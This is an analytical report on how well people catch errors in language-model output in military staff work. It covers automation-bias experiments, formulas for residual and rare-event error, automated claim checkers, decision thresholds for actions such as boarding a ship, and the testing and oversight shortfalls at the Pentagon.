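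### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. It can cause errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military task. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten real ones, with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds,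 they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching on an algorithm's advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People who were better at the task also switched less often. Those who got every practice round right switched on AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

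Some of the advice was correct, so switching was sometimes right and is not the same as automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated the two. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the survey group 9.0%. For rounds with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

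Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion the much bigger problem. That figure is probably too high. The calculation uses 516 cadet rounds, which is almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with a cadet's first answer, so the cadet had no reason to change it.

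The cadets' result is encouraging for military training, but it doesn't prove that training was the cause. The surveys took place three years apart. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%, although the adjusted estimates account for this difference. The experiment could not measure errors of omission. An aircraft label is also a single claim that a person can check against a picture in seconds, while a staff paper may contain 40 claims whose sources are in other documents.

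### Professionals who review AI advice

No public experiment appears to have tested how well intelligence analysts or staff officers catch planted errors in model-written reports under a deadline. The closest evidence comes from studies of doctors.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting them was voluntary, and about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

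The doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, the flawed advice lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better on their own. A good model should also make errors in far fewer than half the cases. But the doctors had training, about twelve minutes per case and other reference material, which is more than many staff officers will have.

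*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested time pressure directly, though with numerical advice instead of text. Pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, the advice led them to change a correct judgment to a wrong one 38 times (about 7%) and a wrong judgment to a correct one 29 times. Time pressure made the errors caused by the advice larger but not more frequent.

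Some evidence, however, suggests that automation bias is weaker when experts do familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The other four all used experts doing work like their own, and the studies among the nine that did the same found much weaker effects. The trial in Pakistan is a reason for caution about this pattern, because its participants were also professionals doing a familiar kind of task.

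In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, software could not distinguish notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from notes by doctors who had not. This suggests that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot, but it doesn't show how many errors they would have caught.

### Why reviewers miss rare and well-written errors

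People miss rare things more often than common ones, even when both are equally visible. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 30 claims expects nothing wrong in the next and needs stronger evidence before objecting. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have documented it in airport baggage screening and radiology.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, measured the effect with students who sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. The students were novices, so this number should not be applied to analysts. But the effect also occurs in professional work, and a good model's errors may be much rarer than one claim in ten.

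An experienced editor can often tell where a writer only half understands the subject, because the text becomes vague or clumsy there. A model's text lacks this warning sign, because its wording stays smooth whether or not it has any evidence. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but notes that the studies it found did not test it directly.

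Readers have other cues. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in which 12 people read long model-written texts and marked what they doubted. Very specific details often made them suspicious. When they knew little about a subject, they tended to feel uneasy about the whole text without being able to pick out a particular claim. Suspicion of detail would be little help with intelligence reports, which are supposed to be full of grid references, times and report numbers. Their standard format also leads readers to assume that somebody has already done the usual checks, as apparently happened with the false report on the Chinese ship.

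### When a better model leaves as many errors

The errors that reach a commander depend on both the model and the reviewer:

residual error = model error × (1 − detection rate)

The detection rate is the share of a model's errors that reviewers find and correct. In a hypothetical case, an older model gets 10% of claims wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. The staff then replaces that model with one that gets 4% wrong.

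| Model and reviewers | Model error | Detection rate | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, alert reviewers | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| Better model, equally alert reviewers | 4% | 80% | 0.8% |
| Better model, relaxed reviewers | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| Better model, very relaxed reviewers | 4% | 20% | 3.2% |

In the third row, the better model does not improve the staff's accuracy, and in the last row their accuracy is lower than before.

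Reviewers can miss many errors when they have come to trust an aid. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

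A more accurate model is usually still the better choice. The share of errors that checkers catch has to fall a long way to cancel a large improvement in the model, and a more accurate model also helps when nobody checks its output. But halving the model's error rate may not halve the errors left in a staff's papers, so the staff has to measure again what share its checkers catch.

Time pressure lowers detection in a simpler way, because reviewers do not reach every claim:

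detection rate = share of claims checked × share of errors caught in those claims

A reviewer who has 30 minutes for a 40-claim paper and spends three minutes on each claim can check ten. Even if the reviewer catches 90% of the errors in those ten, that is only 22.5% of the errors in the whole paper (0.25 × 0.9), which lowers a model error rate of 10% to 7.75%.

The formula has two gaps. It leaves out omissions, and it ignores the true claims that reviewers wrongly "correct".

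### Citations and highlighting

Citations that open at the right page shorten each check. If they cut it from three minutes to one, the reviewer with half an hour can check 30 claims instead of ten, and residual error in the example above falls from 7.75% to 3.25%. Effort also affects whether people correct errors. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

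Explanations are less reliable. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that they can make over-reliance worse, and that they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to a sentence that settles the matter makes checking easy, but three paragraphs of reasoning for a predicted enemy attack usually would not. Showing people more model output does not solve the problem either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people the model's answers to questions on which it had low confidence raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but brought no significant gain where it was wrong.

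Highlighting doubtful claims directs checkers' limited time to where it may be needed most. In the U-Lens study, Mei, Liu and their team tested two displays with 18 people who had to check long model-written texts before handing them over and could do only a limited amount of checking. One display showed confidence cues. The other ranked the doubtful passages, explained each doubt and suggested what to do about it. The second display made checking more efficient and reduced the perceived workload. The study was small, and the participants were not analysts.

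When software highlights claims to check, readers may start to treat the rest as approved. A simulation of errors in US food-aid payments, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), shows how to limit this risk. When reviewers looked only at cases an AI had flagged, lowering the share of errors the AI detected from 100% to 60% cut the number of jurisdictions that met an accuracy target from 21 to 17. When they also gave unflagged cases an ordinary review, the number fell only from 27 to 25. A military staff should likewise spend part of its checking time on claims the software did not highlight.

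### Sampling and second reviewers

A reviewer with little time should first check the claims on which the decision depends, then sample the rest at random. Random sampling alone would probably miss an isolated error. If only one of 40 claims is false, a random ten will miss it 75% of the time. Sampling is better at warning a staff that a draft is bad, because if four of the 40 are false, the ten will include at least one of them 70% of the time.

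A staff may need to do very different amounts of review for models with similar accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracies differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's output and 29.6% of the other's. A likely reason is that the second system's confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong.

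A second reviewer helps if the two opinions are combined in the right way. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of errors, both miss only 4%, so an objection from either should send a claim back to its source. The real figure would be higher than 4%, because two officers who read the same smooth draft will tend to miss the same things. They will be more independent if the second works from the sources without seeing the first one's marks. A majority vote can do harm when errors are rare. In Epping and colleagues' study, when only 10% of cells were cancerous, groups of seven missed more of the cancerous cells than individuals did, because most individuals were already wrong about them.

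Practising on material with many errors may keep reviewers alert. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the real work at 20% but raised it to 50% in the practice items that gave feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work, and asking them for a probability instead of yes or no also helped. A headquarters could do the same with exercise papers in which half the claims are false. It should keep these separate from live reports so that nobody mistakes the false claims for real information.

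Reviewers can also write down their own view before they read the model's output. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. For a staff paper, reviewers could take five minutes to list the points it must contain. The list also helps them notice omissions, which neither citations nor highlighting reveal.

### Automatic claim checkers

An automatic claim checker does the first three steps of a human check. It splits the output into claims, searches a collection for passages about each claim, and judges whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

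HemingwAI, from the contractor ASRC Federal, is a tool for checking language models' answers, aimed at the US military. It breaks each answer into short statements of the form "subject, relation, object", marks them in colour, and links each one to the page that supports or contradicts it. A second, small model rates the answer for completeness, relevance and subjectivity. In one demonstration with Army manuals, the answering model expanded the abbreviation PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI flagged the contradiction and opened the source paragraph containing the correct term, "Priority Intelligence Requirements".

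The only published test of HemingwAI is by its developers. In *HemingwAI*, Adams and Banerjee (2026) describe how they and their colleagues tested it on random runs of 100 items from HaluBench, a public set of about 15,000 questions with answers that people have marked as hallucinated or not. HemingwAI identified true and false answers 11% to 21% more accurately than Llama 3.2, a small general model given the same answers to judge.

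This is weak evidence for buying HemingwAI. Llama 3.2 dates from 2024 and is easy to beat. HemingwAI could also search the reference passages, while the baseline apparently judged each question and answer without them, so much of the gain may come from access to the passages. Overall accuracy also combines missed errors with false alarms, and a staff needs a separate rate for each. Adams and Banerjee add that the company's own military experts tried HemingwAI on Army doctrine and found that its results closely matched their judgment and could reduce the burden of review. Adams and Banerjee give no counts or timings from that trial.

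HemingwAI's confidence score is the share of an answer's claims that it could verify against the collection. It displayed 81.8% for an answer in which it could verify 18 of the 22 claims. This is not the probability that the answer is right, and it gives a trivial date the same weight as the main judgment. An answer would score 100% if every claim were supported by a false source in the collection.

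Checkers work best alongside people who remain alert:

residual error = model error × (1 − checker's detection rate) × (1 − reviewers' detection rate on what remains)

If the model gets 10% of claims wrong, the checker catches 70% of those errors, and reviewers catch 80% of the rest, then 0.6% of claims are still wrong (0.10 × 0.3 × 0.2). If the reviewers trust the checker and catch only 30% of the rest, the figure is 2.1%, slightly worse than the 2% that alert reviewers would achieve without a checker. The errors the checker misses may also be harder for people to find. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found that a model's ratings of medical answers came close to those of doctors, but it still warns of correlated errors when one AI system evaluates another.

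For now, an automated checker can shorten human review but not replace it. The research survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) found no system that fully met its standard for verified intelligence, which requires traceable claims, calibrated confidence, visible disagreements between sources and review by an analyst.

### Whether a human in the loop is a real safeguard

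Officials often answer worries about military AI by pointing to a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this from a human "on the loop", who watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a human "over the loop", who sets goals and reviews overall performance. Only a human in the loop has to look at each output before it takes effect.

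There is good evidence that human review can work. *For the record* reports that review cut clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. West Point cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they received, even with only seconds to decide. Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship. Supporters of human review can add that a person who approves a decision is answerable for it, which software cannot be.

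The conditions behind these successes are often missing in operations. A doctor who corrects a medical note usually knows what the patient said, while an officer who approves an intelligence summary has rarely seen the intercepts. AI also tends to reduce the number of people available to check its output. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to match the targeting performance of a cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 staff. Maven does much more than generate text, but twenty people cannot do all the checks that 2,000 could. In the war with Iran, information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reportedly reached them in minutes.

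People can also make worse judgments than the system they are checking. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Requiring a person to make the final decision would not have prevented the shootdown.

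In *Trust but Verify*, a study of language models, Air Force officer Perry (2026) suggests treating the models as junior lieutenants who are capable but flawed and need constant evaluation. Perry also observes that many commanders prefer an "80 percent solution" now to a perfect one that comes too late. That preference makes sense when the staff knows where a plan's gaps are, but less sense when a fifth of the claims in a paper may be false and nobody knows which ones.

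Whether people can check everything a model writes depends on the workload. If a headquarters produces 30 model-written papers a day with 40 claims each, checking every claim at three minutes apiece takes 60 hours, or seven and a half people working full-time on eight-hour shifts. With two reviewers, the headquarters still has a human in the loop, but they can check only about a quarter of the claims. Which claims they can safely leave unchecked depends on how much error the decision can tolerate.

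A headquarters can measure how well its reviewers check papers. Its software can log how often they open a source before approving a paper, and exercises with planted errors can show how many they catch under a realistic deadline. If reviewers approve a 40-claim paper in four minutes without opening a single source, their signatures record who is responsible for it but provide almost no protection against false claims.

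## How much error different military decisions can bear

A staff with too few reviewers has to choose which claims to check. One error limit cannot suit every decision, because a false claim in a routine letter requires only an apology, while the false claim about the Chinese ship nearly led to an armed boarding.

### What the Pentagon has published

No defence body appears to have published a maximum error rate for language models in staff work, although most of the public documents are American. Two US Department of Defense guides to testing AI come closest, but neither covers language models yet. One of them, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), governs tests under realistic conditions and excludes generative AI until suitable test methods mature. It still tells testers to plan for hallucinations, which it defines as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".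 For the AI it does cover, it lists measures such as accuracy but leaves each program to set the required values.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are unpredictable and sensitive to small changes in the input, and developers modify the systems often. It leaves generative AI to a later edition.

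The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" but gives no figure for acceptable error. It orders defence and intelligence leaders to submit standard test methods for review within 120 days, by early October 2026. It requires publication only "where appropriate", so a classified error limit may exist.

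Some rules that seem to limit false statements have another purpose. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion for buying models. The strategy presents them as a remedy for ideological "tuning" and sets no error rate. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, purchasing guidance followed in October to support the president's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" directives. Johns and colleagues suggest using their test of military law and rules to screen models for defence purchases, but they don't propose a pass mark. This fits CNN's finding, which Schuler repeats, that the military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

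The armed forces have general methods for deciding how much risk to accept. MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, rates each hazard by probability and severity. Severity ranges from negligible to catastrophic, a category that includes any death. The table shows the risk levels for the lowest and highest severity categories, with the example probabilities from the standard's appendix.

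| Probability over an item's life | Risk if the result is negligible | Risk if the result is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 10% or more | Medium | High |
| Probable: 1–10% | Medium | High |
| Occasional: 0.1–1% | Low | High |
| Remote: one in a million to 0.1% | Low | Serious |
| Improbable: below one in a million | Low | Medium |

Because these probabilities cover the whole life of an item, heavy use can put even a very accurate model in the top row. A model that made one fatal error per 10,000 answers would reach a 10% chance of making at least one such error in fewer than 1,100 answers.

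The standard also states that severity and probability are not enough to assess software risk, because engineers can't derive a software function's failure rate from past data as they do for hardware. It therefore bases the required amount of testing partly on how much control the software has. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have a similar method for operations. It rates risks from low to high by probability and consequence, and commanders decide whether to accept them. A staff could use either method for language models, but only after estimating how often the model errs and how much damage an error would do.

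### When a claim is certain enough to act on

Suppose a commander must decide whether to board a ship because of a claim that has probability p of being true. Let C be the cost of acting on a false claim and B the loss from not acting on a true one. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and not acting has an expected cost of p × B. Acting is the better choice when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

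which is the same as requiring p to exceed

p* = C / (B + C)

If a wrongful boarding would do nine times as much harm as letting real weapons components through, the threshold p* is 9/(1 + 9), so the claim must be at least 90% certain. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule uses the same arithmetic, so it deducts nine points for a wrong answer when the threshold is 90%. The intelligence agencies' scale of likelihood defines "very likely" as 80–95%, so a commander who reads only those words can't tell whether the claim meets the 90% threshold.

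Failing to act can also be the worse error. If failing to shelter from a real rocket attack is 19 times as bad as sheltering for nothing, p* is 1/20. Soldiers should then take cover on any warning with more than a 5% chance of being right, even though most such warnings will be false.

Nobody can measure B and C exactly, but when the threshold is high, errors in estimating them change it little. Doubling C, the harm from a wrongful boarding, from 9 to 18 times B raises the threshold from 90% to about 95%.

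Commanders can often check before they decide. A check that settles the matter is worthwhile if the loss from checking is smaller than both p × B, the expected loss from not boarding, and (1 − p) × C, the expected loss from boarding. With B = 1, C = 9 and p = 0.6, these are 0.6 and 3.6, so the commander should accept a loss from checking of up to 0.6, or 60% of the loss from missing a real shipment. A cargo ship spends days at sea, so the loss from having a linguist reread the intercepts would normally be far smaller.

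### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

The p in the formula is the chance that this particular claim is true, which can be far lower than the model's accuracy in testing. Suppose a model screens 100,000 shipping reports for weapons components, and one report in 1,000 describes a real case. The model detects 95% of the real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the other reports.

| | Real cases | Other reports |
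|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged by the model | 95 | 1,998 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or 4.5%, are true. The model classifies about 98% of all reports correctly, but a commander who boarded a ship after every alarm would be wrong more than 19 times out of 20.

Finding more of the real cases would barely help. Even if the model found all 100, only 4.8% of its alarms would be true. To reach the 90% needed for a boarding, it could wrongly flag at most about one in 9,500 harmless reports, a false-alarm rate almost 200 times lower.

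A second source is a more realistic remedy. If it is as accurate as the model and its errors are independent of the model's, an alarm from both has a 69% chance of being true. If a third such source also raises the alarm, the chance rises to 99%. A second model reading the same reports won't provide the same improvement, because models share many of their errors.

A false alarm does little harm if somebody can check it quickly. On 23 October 2023, AI-powered alert systems warned military and political leaders that attacks on US bases in Syria and Iraq had killed American service members, according to an opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2023). Reports from the ground then showed that nobody had died. According to the article, this correction averted a possible military response. The article does not specify what kind of AI produced the alert.

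Checks fail when operators have learned to trust the alarm. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the batteries worked in a largely automatic mode that taught operators to trust them unconditionally. This trust was probably more dangerous because there were far more allied aircraft than Iraqi missiles in the air.

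### From an error rate to a year of errors

A headquarters makes many decisions, so it also needs to know how many harmful errors to expect in total:

harmful errors = outputs × error rate × share of errors with serious consequences × share that nobody catches

Suppose a command produces 10,000 model-written outputs a year. If 2% contain an error, 5% of those errors would have serious consequences, and reviewers miss 20% of them, the command should expect

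10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 2

harmful errors a year. Two is an average. If the errors are independent, the command still has about a 14% chance of a year without any, so one quiet year is poor evidence that the system is safe.

Halving any one factor halves the result if the others stay the same. The others may change, though, because reviewers can become less alert as a model improves.

The share of errors that are serious is the hardest factor to estimate, and it varies the most between uses. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gives the portal's user count in July. If each of 1.7 million users relied on one model-written document a year, the rates above, which assume that one error in 20 is serious, would produce 340 harmful errors. But the portal handles only unclassified material, much of it office work. If only one error in 2,000 were serious,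 the expected number would fall to 3.4. A single figure for the whole department would therefore mean little, and each command has to make separate estimates for letters, supply requests and target reports.

The formula also gives every harmful error the same weight, whether it delays a shipment or kills someone. To compare two uses, a staff has to multiply each use's error count by the average harm per error.

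### Six kinds of decision

The table applies the threshold to six kinds of decision. The ratios are illustrative guesses, not official values, and a commander might reasonably choose others.

| Decision | Can the staff undo it? | Time and available checks | C compared with B | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine correspondence | Yes, with a correction | Hours; rereading | 1 to 1 | 50% |
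| Doctrine lookup | Until someone acts on the answer | Minutes; the cited page | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Supply estimate | Until the trucks leave | Hours or days; a calculator and unit records | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Warning to take cover | Yes | Seconds or minutes; perhaps another sensor | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Boarding or strike | No | Minutes to days; original intercepts, imagery | 9 to 1 or more | 90% or more |
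| Nuclear alert | Perhaps not, if the other side responds | Minutes; independent sensors | No credible estimate | A model's claim alone is never enough |

The last column shows the minimum certainty that would justify acting if nobody could check, and isn't a target. By the formula, an officer could send a letter with a 51% chance of being right, but rereading it takes a minute, so the officer should do that first.

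For supplies, the staff can lower C instead of becoming more certain. Overestimating wastes trucks and underestimating strands vehicles, so planners add a reserve. In the earlier fuel example, the unit needed 48,000 gallons. A 20% reserve would cover the addition error that produced 42,000 gallons, but not the wrong planning factor that produced 19,200, so somebody still has to look for large errors.

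Warnings can bear the most error, but only for a time. Each false alarm takes half an hour from the soldiers who shelter, and after enough of them, soldiers stop going to the shelters. Further false alarms then do more harm than the lost half hour. The command should raise the threshold for a warning if it sees people starting to ignore warnings.

Approving a strike takes more than weighing the probability of an error against the harm it would do. Kane and Chaudhry point out that US targeting doctrine calls for positive identification of the target, an estimate of the harm to civilians and a legal review before a commander approves a strike. A 90% chance that a building is a headquarters does not replace any of these steps. CNN reports that the law makes commanders responsible for their decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process they may use AI.

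In a nuclear alert, both B and C could be national catastrophes, so their ratio depends on two guesses that nobody can test. Real attacks are also so rare that nearly every alarm would be false. If an attack occurred on one day in a million, a system that detected every attack but raised a false alarm on one day in 10,000 would be right in only about 1% of its alarms.

### How many trials prove an error rate

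A supplier might claim that its model makes fewer than one error per 1,000 answers. If the true error rate is r, the chance that the model answers n independent, randomly chosen questions without an error is (1 − r)ⁿ. To support the supplier's claim with 95% confidence, testers need enough questions that a model exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/r

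The last column shows how long it takes to grade the answers at three minutes each.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed without an error | Grading time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 15 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 150,000 hours |

A single error in the test raises the number of answers needed for the 1-in-1,000 limit from about 3,000 to about 4,700. The last row corresponds to "improbable" in the safety standard and requires more answers than any staff could grade by hand.

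The graders also have to be accurate. If they miss 20% of errors, a perfect score on 2,995 questions shows only that the true rate is below about 1 in 800.

Less demanding limits need fewer trials. For example, 29 error-free cases would be enough to show that at least 90% of a model's alarms about hidden weapons are true. But each case has to be such an alarm, and a command may see only a few a year. Exercises can supply more, but a test against an invented enemy doesn't prove much about how reliable the alarms are when a real enemy hides its cargo.

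Error has to be measured again after a model update, because the new version may fail on questions that the old one answered correctly. The Department of War wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. A command that graded 100 answers a day, which is five hours of work, would take 30 days to grade 3,000, and the next version might arrive just then. The operational test manual requires a new assessment of effectiveness after updates to the systems it covers, but it does not cover language models.

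Testers who put the same questions to both versions only have to grade the answers whose meaning has changed. They should keep the questions secret, as the manual requires for its independent test data, because a developer who trains a model on them can raise its score without making it more reliable.

The Pentagon has few people to do this. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing its responsible use of AI had filled only three of ten authorised positions by February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry report that Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the staff of the operational test office roughly in half in 2025. They also report that Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight committee, and that by August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. Vincent (2026) reports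 in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would add reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Contractors' reports could help, but someone else would still have to repeat any tests that suppliers run on their own models.

### Whether delay costs more than error

In their January strategy, the Pentagon's leaders tell the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not fully behave as intended. The strategy treats testing and certification as possible "blockers" and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The Navy's strategy makes the same trade-off, according to The Decoder. The Jerusalem Post writes that officials quoted in CNN's report on the Chinese ship justified moving quickly by saying the United States may one day face China or another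 adversary that is a step ahead.

In terms of the threshold, they argue that B is large. They are clearly right about some decisions. A crew under missile attack can't wait for a second opinion, and an analyst with ten thousand untranslated messages may miss the important one without a model's help. But B differs from one decision to the next, so a staff can't use a general preference for speed to decide how certain it must be before it boards a ship.

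The harm from a delay also depends on what is delayed. A staff that is denied models altogether loses everything the models would contribute, while a staff that spends a month testing a new version loses only that version's improvement over the one already in use. If the old version makes errors in 3% of outputs and the new one in 2%, a command that produces 10,000 outputs a year, or about 820 in 30 days, would have about eight extra errors while it waits. At the rates used above for serious and uncaught errors, that would mean 0.08 harmful errors. If the new version turns out to be worse on the command's own work, the month of testing will have prevented harm.

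Inkstick criticises the strategy for measuring success by how fast the department adopts technology rather than by how reliable the technology is. The criticism is mostly fair, because the strategy requires monthly figures on deployment speed but none on errors. However, it also calls for measures of "mission impact", which could include errors if they were well designed.

Kane and Chaudhry support much of the Pentagon's effort to remove barriers, but they argue that testing speeds up adoption because soldiers bypass systems they do not trust. They would approve a model's cybersecurity faster but keep a separate, independent test of whether the model does what its supplier promises. Separating the two makes sense because a network security review doesn't show whether a model invents facts.

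### Whether human error is the right comparison

People make mistakes too, so a staff that rejects every imperfect model may keep a worse process. American intelligence analysts were wrong about the Yinhe's cargo without using a language model. If officers make errors in 4% of their supply estimates and checked model drafts have errors in 2%, a staff that refuses to use the model until its error rate falls to 0.1% would make more errors in the meantime.

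The comparison requires a measure of human accuracy, which is often missing. Kane and Chaudhry report one of the few available, from a 2024 test in which the 18th Airborne Corps found that the Maven targeting system identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. They note that no newer figures are public, so nobody outside the program knows whether the gap has closed. The test also covered only objects in images, not the accuracy of written reports.

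A model can do more harm than people at the same error rate if it produces far more work. If officers write 100 papers with a 4% error rate, four contain errors. A model that writes 1,000 papers at 2% produces 20 with errors, though the extra papers may be worth having. Kane and Chaudhry cite a more serious case from +972 Magazine's investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers put its error rate at about 10%, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly flagged. Reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each decision to kill. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

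A model can also repeat the same error in many places at once. If twenty headquarters use the same model, they may all receive the same wrong answer on the same day, whereas twenty officers who misread a manual will probably misread it in different ways, and their colleagues may notice. A comparison with people should therefore include the total number of errors and how many occur together, as well as the average rate.

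### Decisions that should not rest on an unverified claim

Some critics reject the idea of an acceptable error rate in combat. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that "good enough" is a liability in national security and that the most accurate AI is also the safest. It recommends that the Pentagon statistically certify each system as fit for its purpose. But statistical certification still requires someone to set an acceptable error rate.

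A stricter rule would forbid a boarding, a strike or a change in nuclear alert based on a model's unverified claim, however good the model's record. The reasons for this rule are that nobody can undo these decisions, testers cannot gather enough realistic cases to prove a very low error rate, and an adversary can plant material designed to cause the most damaging error. The rule also adds little burden when a check is available, as it was for the Chinese ship.

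Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI is not making lethal ones, CNN reports. But the people who planned to intercept the ship relied on a false claim from a chatbot, so a rule about who decides would not have helped. Someone would have had to open the intercepts first if there had been a rule about which claims may support the decision.

A commander following the strict rule might have to let a missile launcher escape because no analyst had time to confirm a model's reading of an intercept. That loss is easier to accept if the rule covers only attacks, so that the commander can still take protective steps, such as moving troops or sending them to shelter, based on the unverified claim.

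The rule also has to define verification. It should require a named person to trace the claim to the original intercept or image and confirm that the source supports the claim as worded. A second model's agreement or an officer's signature on a summary should not count, because neither adds evidence. For a claim that could start a war, the rule should also require a second, independent source, because the person in the intercept may be lying.
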